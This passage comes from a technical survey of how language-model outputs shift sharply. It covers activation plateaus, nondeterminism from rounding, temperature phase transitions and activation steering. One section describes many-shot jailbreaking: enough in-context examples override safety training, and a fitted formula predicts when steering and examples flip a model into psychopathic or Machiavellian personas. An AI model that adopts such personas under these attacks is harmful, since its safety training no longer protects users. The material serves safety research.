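They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured sharpness by taking the steepest slope of each curve and finding the median over all pairs. A straight line has a slope of 1, while an S-shaped logistic curve with a steepest slope of 5 makes 80% of its rise within about 22% of the path. The median slope increased with model size in both families. It also increased during training, starting from nearly straight curves in models with random weights. The plateaus are therefore learned, rather than a by-product of the transformer design.

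The results for unrelated passages are harder to interpret than those for the house example, because the experiment replaces only the last token's activation and keeps the rest of the first prompt. The two house prompts differ only in the last word, so α = 1 reproduces the second prompt exactly. For unrelated passages, it creates a mixture that neither text would produce.

Nobody has measured how wide the stable regions are or how many exist, and the evidence on their size is indirect. Earlier research divided networks into polytopes, small regions in which a network acts as an exactly linear function. Between two dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (internal switches) changed sign, which suggests at least as many polytope borders, but the output jumped only once. A stable region therefore seems to span many polytopes. Janiak and colleagues saw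 similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Plateaus surround real activations

Some points in activation space have no plateau around them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared activations from real text with artificial ones that had similar statistics, and found that the output changed less around the real ones. When they moved a real activation towards another real one, the output changed fastest after an average distance of about 21, roughly halfway to the target. When they moved it towards random points about equally far away, the fastest change came later, at about 26.

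In the most recent study of this kind, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues moved along a circle through two activations, which keeps the activation's length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed with the angle. The layers squeeze neighbouring activations together where this speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. Between two real activations, there was usually a barrier of high speed with a slow stretch on each side, while two artificial activations generally shared one slow stretch. A classifier that used only the height of the barrier ranked a real pair above an artificial one in 94% to more than 99% of comparisons, depending on the model.

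Finlayson and colleagues call the slow stretches attracting basins. In the pitchfork equation, a basin is defined by where a process finally comes to rest. The term has a weaker meaning here because a transformer stops after a limited number of layers, each with different weights. In many of their experiments, they removed all surrounding text except a start-of-sequence marker, so the barriers might look different in a long conversation. Still, they found signs of active correction. As artificial activations passed through more layers, their lengths came to grow at nearly the same rate as those of real ones.

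### Error correction and the angle that breaks a plateau

One theory of why models learn plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then have to overlap, so each active feature also produces a faint false signal for others. To compute reliably, the network must ignore these false signals but still respond to features that are really present. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested one consequence of this theory, that a push along one feature should have more effect than an equally large push spread over two.

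They rotated an activation a by an angle θ towards a chosen direction:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, but a straight-line blend changes it. For example, halfway between two perpendicular activations of equal length, the blend is 71% as long as either.

The main tests rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. For each pair of directions, the researchers found the largest change that each direction could cause alone and set a threshold at half the smaller of the two. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the change exceeds this threshold.

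They then measured this angle for mixtures of the two directions and fitted an exponent p to

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If p = 2, only the total size of the push matters once each direction has been scaled by its own angle. If p is larger, a mixture has to be pushed further than a pure direction.

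| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that contrast in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler parts | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions from a search for the largest effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
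| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for contrasting concepts held in five other models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold and the measure of output. It is good evidence that models treat some meaningful directions differently from arbitrary ones, but the effect is small. If two directions have the same plateau-breaking angle θ₁, an even mixture of them breaks the plateau at an angle θ, where sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₁. At the median for contrasting concepts, p = 2.3, the mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction. If each feature had its own independent threshold, it would have to go 41% further.

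Poorly chosen directions may explain part of the gap. In a toy network whose true features were known, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4. The exponents fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. But a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature. In a preliminary search, the directions with the highest exponents did not otherwise behave like features.

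The exponent is also a poor measure of how flat a plateau is, because even a response that rises in a straight line has a half-height point. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might come from general robustness that the model has learned, or from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the normal range, without any correction of individual features. Their curves show plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues reported does not hold for every combination of Gemma model and measurement method.

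### Does GPT-2 cross a fold?

An informal forum post from 2026 uses catastrophe theory, which classifies the typical ways a smooth system's resting states appear and vanish as its parameters change, to interpret a jump in GPT-2. After the text "The temperature was 98.", GPT-2 gives an 88% probability that the next token is a digit, which would make the full stop a decimal point. The author computed the average difference between the activations of sentence-ending full stops and decimal points, using four examples of each, and added it at layer 3 with increasing strength. At a strength of 20, the probability of a digit was still 88%, but at 30 it was 0.1%. None of 100 random directions caused such a jump.

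The post calls this jump a fold. Its author also finds that the strength needed for the jump depends on the prompt, and treats context as a second parameter, which would make the whole pattern a cusp. The author acknowledges that the classical theorem does not strictly apply, because GPT-2 has 12 separate layers rather than a continuous flow.

At a fold, the system's stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish, so moving the parameter back a little does not undo the jump. A single pass through GPT-2 cannot behave this way, because it gives exactly one output for each activation. Raising the strength and then lowering it again must trace the same curve. The post reports that a switch from decimal point to sentence end needs a strength of about 24 and the reverse switch about 100, but those figures come from different prompts and show only that some prompts start further from the boundary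 than others. If the layers are treated as steps in time, the added vector changes the starting point, so the switch would be a crossing between basins rather than a fold. A steep but smooth response explains the measurements equally well.

The gap between the leading logits also changed about 70 times faster in the critical range than before it, so the softmax function alone does not explain the jump. The evidence covers only a few prompts in small models, and a test on words with two meanings, such as "bat", was inconclusive.

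### Plateaus at the scale of rounding

In exact arithmetic, a tiny change in a smooth network's input would produce a proportionally tiny change in its output. Rounding replaces this smooth response with plateaus and jumps. Islam and colleagues moved the input of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, in extremely small steps and recorded the final hidden state, the vector from which a model computes its logits. Most steps left this vector unchanged, and a few made it jump.

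In many of the flat stretches, the stored input did not change because the steps were smaller than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, which is about 10⁻⁹ for numbers near 0.01. As the total shift grows, one of the thousands of numbers in a token's input eventually rounds to a different value, and the hidden state jumps. Along almost every direction that Islam and colleagues tested, this happened after a total shift of around 10⁻¹⁰.

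Instability was measured as the change in the hidden state divided by the size of the step. Its median was zero, but its mean was between 260,000 and 8.8 million. Suppose, for example, that the output jumps once, by 0.001, over 10,000 steps of 10⁻¹⁴ each. The slope at the jump is 10¹¹, so the mean slope is 10 million and the median is zero, even though the output moves by only 0.001 in total. In the actual tests, the largest drift over a whole sweep was 0.0146, and in three of the four combinations of model and dataset it was below 0.0004.

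Whether such a drift changes a token depends on the logit margin. If h is the hidden state and w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors of the two leading tokens, the margin is (w₁ − w₂) · h. A drift Δh can change it by at most

‖w₁ − w₂‖ · ‖Δh‖

The average margins in these tests were between 0.5 and 1. A drift of 0.0146 could close a margin of 0.5 only if the length of w₁ − w₂ were at least 34. In the three combinations with small drifts, the lowest margin during the sweep equalled the average margin to four decimal places.

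The fragmented pattern, in which about 16% of neighbouring grid cells had different winning tokens, came from an unusual situation that Islam and colleagues created deliberately. They shifted the input for "The capital of France is" until two tokens were almost tied, although one normally has a clear lead. The 16% figure therefore applies to near-ties and does not measure how often they occur.

Islam and colleagues call the behaviour chaotic, but one of their experiments suggests that the underlying function is much smoother. Rounding noise pushed a single estimate of its slope in one direction above 900. When they averaged 100 runs with tiny random shifts, the estimate settled near 600, close to the 615 they had computed from the model's derivatives.

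### Why the same request gets different answers

Rounding errors matter in everyday use because the order of addition can vary from run to run, which can change the rounded sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different sums when added in 10,000 random orders.

A language model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how busy the server is, because the program that multiplies matrices chooses how to split up the additions partly by the number of requests it processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts with standard software. A common explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this is not usually the cause.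 Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical results.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changes a token. They compared requests processed in batches with a reference run whose order of addition did not depend on the batch, and counted tokens only up to the first difference. In five models on three benchmarks, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens changed. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics was 0.48%. If tokens changed independently at that rate, about 62% of 200-token answers would have at least one changed token.

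Chu and colleagues measured how far a model's keys and values, the stored information about earlier tokens that it reuses at each step, deviated from those in a reference run. The deviation stayed level until the first different token and then rose at least 12-fold, so tracking its size would give no warning of the change. They were looking for the kind of drift that *LLM-42* (2026) describes, in which small numerical differences spread across layers and decoding steps until they affect a token.

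A small logit margin warns that the top token may change, but with many false alarms. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a half-billion-parameter model on texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all with margins below 0.05. But 1,405 positions had margins that small, so more than 95% of the alarms would have been false. Chu and colleagues had to recheck 18.6% of Llama's tokens to make its output fully repeatable, and 49.5% of the tokens from a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In the reasoning model, about 10% of the replacement tokens were not among the 50 most likely, so a small margin between the top two tokens does not explain every change.

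The number format sets the size of the rounding errors. BF16 stores three fewer binary digits than FP16, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest nonzero change in the margin was exactly 2³ = 8 times as large in BF16. In a comparison on one processor, the top token changed at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. The effect on probabilities is small even in BF16. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, for one reasoning model on two processors, the top token's probability had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points in BF16 and 0.07 in FP16.

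The answer often stays the same when the output text changes. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, gave 3,380 questions to a 4-billion-parameter model under various server settings. Some settings, such as reusing work on the shared beginning of several prompts, save time or memory and would not change the result in exact arithmetic. Others store numbers in 8 bits. The table shows how often a change of setting altered the text, and how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

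| What changed | Texts, standard software | Grades, standard software | Texts, batch-invariant software | Grades, batch-invariant software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server restarted | 24.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests in a different order | 29.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven settings that are exact in theory | 28–31% | 1.5–1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Stored keys and values in 8 bits | 54.2% | 3.4% | 58.2% | 3.9% |
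| Model weights in 8 bits | 55.4% | 3.4% | 55.7% | 3.4% |

In one of Rane's examples, a setting from the third row added one word to a restated sentence, and the model's answer to a word problem changed from the correct 26 to 13. Changes from wrong to right were about as common, so overall accuracy hardly changed. With standard software, storing keys and values in 8 bits turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong compared with one reference run. A developer who checks only average accuracy would miss these changes.

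Long answers were the most vulnerable, presumably because they contain more near-ties. Rane found that the length of an answer predicted a changed grade almost as well as its logit margins. Rane tested one small model on one processor, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Du and colleagues found larger effects when they switched between BF16 and FP16. In six models, 49% to 100% of the texts changed, and for one 3-billion-parameter model, 19% of grade-school mathematics answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. On a programming benchmark, 26% of that model's texts were identical in the two formats, but 98% of the programs had the same test result.

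### What deterministic computation fixes

Batch-invariant software keeps other users' requests from affecting a model's output. In Rane's tests, it produced identical output across every restart and reordering and ran about 4% slower, although Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite slowdowns of about a factor of two for such methods. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

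Results repeat exactly only if the model, the software and the type of processor all stay the same, and real services often mix several of each (*DiFR*, 2025). Large models also run on several processors at once, and adding up their partial results is another source of variation (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, 2025). Du and colleagues found that settings that make repeated runs identical within BF16 and within FP16 do not make the two formats agree with each other.

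If two tokens have almost the same score, a deterministic system always picks the same one for a given prompt, but not necessarily the better one, and a slight rewording can still reverse the choice. If one token begins an answer and the other a refusal, the system will either always answer that prompt or always refuse it.

Developers can instead train a model to have fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty for small margins during training. The share of texts that differed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes happened at margins as large as before, so the training did not lower the margin needed to rule them out.

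A test at a single text length could also make a system seem fully repeatable when it is not. For one model in the same study, batching changed more than half of the margins in texts of 256 tokens but none in texts of 512 tokens, because at 512 tokens the software happened to add numbers in the same order with or without batching.

### What a real prompt can change

Text changes by whole tokens, so a user can type either of the two house prompts but can't type most of the points between them in the blending experiment, such as the one 43% of the way along. The results of Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that these artificial points may also behave differently from real activations. Edits earlier in a prompt are more relevant, since they can shift the last token's activation without changing the token itself. It would be useful to measure how large these shifts are for ordinary rewordings,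 compared with the distance to the nearest boundary. If the shifts are usually much smaller, plateaus would help explain why most rewordings have little effect.

A prompt can also strengthen a feature such as gender or the language of the text, but it will change many other features too. Developers can instead rotate an activation in one chosen direction, or add a vector to it as in the GPT-2 experiment. This is known as steering, and users can't do it with text because it requires access to the model's internals.

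Editing a prompt can't shift a token's input by 10⁻¹⁰, because each token has a fixed list of input numbers. However, the server's load and settings can produce similar differences through rounding, even when the prompt stays the same. The prompt's length can also change the order of addition, and its content determines how often the model reaches a near-tie. When adding a word changes the answer, the cause may be the word's meaning or a different rounding error. To tell which, an experimenter can run both versions several times under varying server loads, or use batch-invariant software and check the logit margin where the answers first differ.

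## Varying temperature, examples in the prompt and steering strength

Measuring where and how sharply a model's output changes requires a setting that experimenters can vary in small steps over a wide range. Language models have three such settings: the sampling temperature, the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector. Researchers disagree about whether temperature causes a true phase transition. For the number of examples and the steering strength, a formula with four fitted numbers predicts where the model's answer switches.

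### Finding a transition without an order parameter

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that doesn't require the experimenter to know in advance what will change, as counting the pieces of a sphere does. It measures how well an ideal observer could tell, from one output, whether the setting that produced it was above or below a given value.

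They run the model at evenly spaced values of the control parameter. For each point between two values, they pool the outputs from the L nearest values on either side. If P(x) is the probability of a text x on the left and Q(x) its probability on the right, the measure they mostly use works out as

D = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

where the sum covers all possible texts. D is 0 if the two sides are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. Suppose the only outputs are "True" and "False". If the share of "True" is 10% on the left and 90% on the right, D is 0.64. If the shares are 50% and 55%, D is only 0.0025. Nobody can list all possible texts, but a language model supplies the exact probability of any text it generates, so a large sample gives a good estimate.

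Arnold and colleagues look for peaks in D and call them phase transitions, a term they use for any sudden shift in behaviour. For small steps, D is proportional to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how fast a distribution changes with a parameter. A peak therefore shows where the output changes fastest. Every smooth S-shaped response also has such a point, so a peak alone does not distinguish a phase transition from a crossover.

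They first put an integer T into the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and generated 10,280 outputs of ten tokens for each value of T. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, D peaked clearly around 42 and was nearly flat elsewhere. D also peaked there for a chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, but not for the base version of either model, which lacks training in following instructions. The abrupt change is correct here because the right answer changes at 42.

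When the prompt was just an integer, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 on as two. The Llama and Mistral tokenizers have no such break, and those models had no peak there. Adding one to a number can therefore change the network's input more than a user would expect.

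Arnold and colleagues varied the temperature of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters and generated 20,480 short continuations of one sentence at each setting. D peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Below the lower peak the output hardly varied, between the peaks it was varied but sensible, and above the upper peak it was random.

A near-tie between two tokens could produce the lower peak by itself. If their logits differ by Δ, the softmax formula implies that their probabilities change fastest at a temperature of about Δ/4. A peak at 0.02 would therefore fit a logit difference of about 0.08. A near-tie would also help explain why Arnold and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depends strongly on the prompt.

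The position of a peak also depends on how the experimenter spaces the settings. *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum* (Issa and Scalettar, 2026) showed this for a closely related method applied to simulated magnets. In a small magnet, the error in the estimated critical temperature varied by a factor of two, depending on whether the steps were even in T, ln T or 1/T. These differences shrink as the system grows. For the two nearly tied tokens, the fastest change is at a temperature of Δ/4.1 with even steps in T and Δ/2.4 with even steps in ln T. With even steps in 1/T, there is no peak at any finite temperature.

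### Does temperature cause a phase transition?

One has to vary the size of a system to tell a phase transition from a crossover. The interacting parts of a text are its tokens, so the relevant size is the length of the text, not the number of model parameters.

Arnold and colleagues doubt that their upper peak is a phase transition, because they found a similar change in a simple model that draws each word according to its overall frequency, regardless of the other words. Words that do not influence one another cannot change collectively, so the change in that model must be a crossover. Measured by D, it would still look more dramatic in longer texts, because the Fisher information of N independent words is N times that of one. A test that varies text length therefore has to look for growth faster than in proportion to N.

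The best evidence for a real transition comes from Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. For their main results, they generated text with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, replaced each word with its part of speech, and measured whether a proper noun at one position makes another more likely further on. A 2024 version of the study also used GPT-2. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero, so even distant parts of a text were related. At 1.6, it fell to zero within a short distance. At 1, it followed a power law, roughly r^(−0.2) for a distance r, so at a distance of 1,000 it would still be about a quarter of its value at a distance of 1.

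To test the effect of text length, they computed the integrated correlation

τ = N · Var(m)

where m is the share of proper nouns in a text of N words. If the words were independent, the variance would fall as 1/N and τ would stay constant. If some texts are full of proper nouns from beginning to end and others have hardly any, the variance stays the same and τ grows in proportion to N. Nakaishi and colleagues found such growth below a temperature of about 1 and a constant τ above it. The low-temperature texts typically got stuck repeating a phrase, such as "The number of schools in the United States". The results were similar for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for models trained on five other languages, and for an analysis that recorded only where the spaces were.

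They go further and argue that natural language itself sits at a critical point, partly because the model predicts real text best at a temperature near 1. But training fits the model's probabilities to real text at a temperature of 1, so its predictions should be best near there whether or not a transition is nearby.

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, report a second-order phase transition in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had the models continue Wikipedia texts for 1,024 tokens and computed an "energy" from the dot products between token vectors. In every model, the curve of energy against temperature bent at about 1.2, and they fitted the curve with the standard formula for a critical point. This is much weaker evidence, because a smooth curve can also bend and they tested only one text length.

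In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) found power laws without any sign of a critical temperature. The power law at a temperature of 1 may therefore not indicate a phase transition, although power laws are typical of critical points. Their main artificial language starts with one symbol, and every symbol generates two, giving 1,024 tokens after ten rounds. Because the rules are known, they could calculate the exact probability of each next token and apply a temperature to it without training a network. The information one token gives about another decayed approximately as a power law in the distance between them at every temperature they tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

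The tree structure explains why. Two tokens at distance r are typically about 2 log₂ r steps apart on the tree. If every step multiplies their correlation by a factor q, the result is

q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ q)

which is a power law for any q between 0 and 1. For q = 0.9, the correlation falls as r^(−0.30). Kühn and Rosenow obtained this by comparing their language to a simple magnet on a tree, and they present it as an interpretation rather than a proof.

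In such a language, even the integrated correlation τ could grow with text length. If the correlation falls as r^(−η) with η below 1, τ grows roughly as N^(1−η). At η = 0.2, going from 128 to 1,024 words would raise τ about 5.3-fold, compared with 8-fold if the correlation levelled off above zero. The proportional growth that Nakaishi and colleagues report is therefore more informative than growth alone, but a slowly falling correlation is hard to distinguish from one that levels off over a short range of lengths. Kühn and Rosenow stress that their result does not rule out a transition in real language models. At high temperatures, noise left them with as few as three levels of the tree to fit the power law.

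Other artificial languages may behave differently. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, report a genuine transition in one whose rules depend on neighbouring symbols. They varied the text length from 16 to 4,096 symbols and measured how strongly one symbol dominated the text. Near one temperature, the fluctuations of this order parameter grew with text length, and the curves for different lengths coincided after rescaling. But their temperature is part of the grammar's rules and does not act on next-token probabilities, so the result does not transfer directly to a chatbot's temperature setting.

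A decisive test on real models would apply the same approach to texts of perhaps 100 to 100,000 tokens, generated at closely spaced temperatures around 1. In a phase transition, the range of temperatures over which the text changes would keep narrowing as the texts got longer, whereas in a crossover the narrowing would stop. A phase transition would also keep τ growing in proportion to N below one fixed temperature.

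The context window, the amount of preceding text that the model can use, would have to grow as well. If a model uses only a fixed number of preceding tokens and gives every possible next token some probability, its text is a finite Markov chain. The influence of the opening text eventually fades, and the chain's long-run statistics vary smoothly at any temperature above zero. A fixed model therefore cannot have a strict phase transition in temperature, though this may be apparent only in extremely long texts.

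### Examples in the prompt as evidence

If a prompt includes questions already answered in a certain style, a language model tends to continue in that style. Enough examples can override safety training, and researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for how many examples this takes and how steering changes that number.

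The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a given statement was something they would say. Before this question, the prompt showed N others with answers that all matched a target persona, such as a psychopathic one. The steering method was much like that in the GPT-2 experiment, with the average difference between matching and non-matching answers as the vector and m as its strength.

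Let c be the target persona, c′ the model's default behaviour and x the examples. Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the preference before any examples. It does not depend on x, so we can write it as a constant b. A negative b means the default is more likely.

The second term is the evidence from the examples. Earlier studies found that a model's error in predicting the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α, and Bigelow and colleagues assume that the evidence added by each example falls in the same way. Summing A/n^α over N examples gives about γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α), whereas the total would be proportional to N if every example counted equally.

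Steering adds the remaining term. Suppose that the log odds depend linearly on the activation v, as w · v plus a constant. Adding m times a vector d then raises the log odds by m(w · d). Writing a for w · d gives the full formula:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)). It passes 50% when the log odds are zero, so the crossover comes at

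N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose γ = 2, b = −12 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are −12 + 2√N, and N* is 36. If steering adds 4 to the log odds, they become −8 + 2√N, and N* falls to 16.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability when steering adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 49 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

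Without steering, the probability rises smoothly from 0.12 at 25 examples to 0.88 at 49, and each example adds at most about 4 percentage points. But with greedy decoding, the answer to a typical question switches when N passes 36. Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes a crossover, although they use the terms "phase" and "phase boundary".

A stronger initial preference delays the change and makes it sharper relative to the number of examples. If b is −24 instead of −12, N* is 144, and the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between 121 and 169 examples. A developer who tests this model with up to 100 examples would see almost no effect.

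### How well the crossover formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on five personas: one psychopathic, one Machiavellian, one narcissistic, and two that held that morality or life has no meaning. For each model and persona, they fitted a, b, γ and α to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 example counts (from 0 to 128) and 29 steering strengths. Each average came from 100 random sets of examples.

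They then left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.97 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen. For Llama-3.1-70B, which took up the personas after only a few examples, predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also worked for a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96), and somewhat less well for personas that the models already tended towards (0.87).

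These are good results for such a simple formula, but the test is easier than it sounds. Most of the missing steering strengths lay between those used to fit the formula, so it mainly had to interpolate. Stronger steering also moves the crossover steadily earlier, and any smooth curve that captures this trend will correlate well with the data. Correlation does not measure the size of the errors, since predictions that were always double the true values would still correlate perfectly.

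All four numbers have to be fitted again for each new model and persona, and the fitting data included prompts beyond the crossover. A safety team would want to forecast the crossover from prompts below it. Small errors in the fitted numbers can change such a forecast substantially. In the worked example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.55 moves N* from 36 to 54. One could test such a forecast on the existing data by fitting the formula only to prompts with few examples.

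If the formula holds, the log odds can be used to predict a switch before the most likely answer changes. For a yes-or-no question, the log odds are essentially the logit margin between the two answers. In the worked example, they are −8 after 4 examples, −6 after 9 and −4 after 16. Plotted against √N, these points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at N = 36. Predicting the switch this way requires a good estimate of α and a question with two fixed answers. In an open-ended reply, there may be no single token that represents the choice. The formula also describes averages over many sets of examples, so a particular prompt may switch earlier or later.

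### Where steering stops being predictable

The formula's assumption that steering has a steady effect holds only over a limited range of strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, it held up to a strength of about 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and about 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of a matching answer moved towards 50%, the level of random guessing, even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that stronger steering generally brought out the intended concept more, but beyond a certain point could noticeably reduce fluency and the ability to follow instructions.

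Even within the working range, the effect of a given strength depends on how close the model is to the crossover. In the worked example, adding 4 to the log odds raises the probability by 76 percentage points after 25 examples but by only 12 after 9. A strength that developers choose in short chats may therefore have a different effect in an agent, whose context also contains tool descriptions and earlier steps. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) criticises attempts to summarise the difference between chat and agent use as a single ratio measured at one strength. That ratio holds at other strengths only if the two response curves are proportional, and S-shaped curves with different crossovers are not proportional.

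Steering can also change properties other than the intended one. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of random whole numbers between 0 and 999 and examined its probabilities for the next number. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the bell-shaped (normal) distribution that had produced the sequence. When the researchers varied the mean of this distribution from 300 to 700, the model's activations lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from one end of the curve towards the other moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions much too spread out. Steering along the curve largely avoided this.

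### When the input suddenly changes

The crossover formula assumes that all the examples support the same conclusion. Sarfati and colleagues also tested a change in the evidence partway through. They drew 1,000 numbers from a distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then changed only the mean, to 700.

The mean of the model's predictions quickly moved to about 700. Their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value, so the model was temporarily very uncertain. A simple mixture of the old and new distributions does not explain this, because its spread would be back to normal once its mean reached 700. It seems more likely that the model's probabilities matched the mean of the new numbers before they matched their spread.

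An observer who gave all the numbers equal weight would adapt far more slowly. After 300 new numbers, the average of the whole sequence is still only

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392

The model must therefore give recent numbers more weight or treat the switch as the start of something new. A formula that only counts examples can't account for either. If 100 harmless exchanges come before 20 harmful examples, the result may depend on their order as well as their totals.

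When Sarfati and colleagues alternated between two distributions every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster to the later switches than to the first. They call this early evidence that the model had learned the switching pattern itself.

The wide spread appears only after the input has changed, so it does not warn of a switch. A monitor could still use it to detect that the model's predictions have not yet settled. The evidence comes from numerical sequences and mainly from one small model without chat training, so researchers would first need to check whether a similar period of uncertainty appears when a conversation changes direction.

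## A formula for when a response turns from good to bad

Resampling can show where an answer changed course, and the belief model's crossover formula can predict a switch once its four parameters are fitted. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University propose a formula with no parameters to fit, which gives the number of acceptable outputs a model will write before it turns to false, harmful or off-topic ones. Their first version, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), describes a single attention head, the basic unit of self-attention. In 2026 they tested the formula on small language models and extended the theory to many layers.

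### One attention head

The theory represents each kind of content by one vector: A for a neutral prompt, B for good output and D for bad output. Each vector can represent a single token or a group of sentences with similar meaning. The dot product of two vectors, written A·B, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.

The attention head takes the dot product of the latest item with every item so far, including itself. It applies softmax to these dot products and uses the results as weights to compute c, an average of all the items. Under greedy decoding, the next output is the kind of content whose vector has the largest dot product with c.

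Suppose the prompt is A and the model has already written n good outputs. The latest item is then B, so A has a weight proportional to exp(A·B) and each B has a weight proportional to exp(B·B). The average is

c = [exp(A·B) A + n exp(B·B) B] / [exp(A·B) + n exp(B·B)]

Bad output wins when c·D is larger than c·B. The denominator is positive and does not affect the comparison, so the condition is

exp(A·B) · A·(D − B) + n exp(B·B) · B·(D − B) > 0

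The first term is the prompt's contribution, which is negative if the prompt favours good output. The second grows with every good output, provided that B·D is larger than B·B. Good content then has a larger dot product with the bad vector than with its own, so each good output brings the turn closer. Setting the sum to zero gives

n* = [A·(B − D) / B·(D − B)] · exp(A·B − B·B)

and rounding up gives the number of good outputs before the first bad one. A longer prompt adds one term to the numerator for each item.

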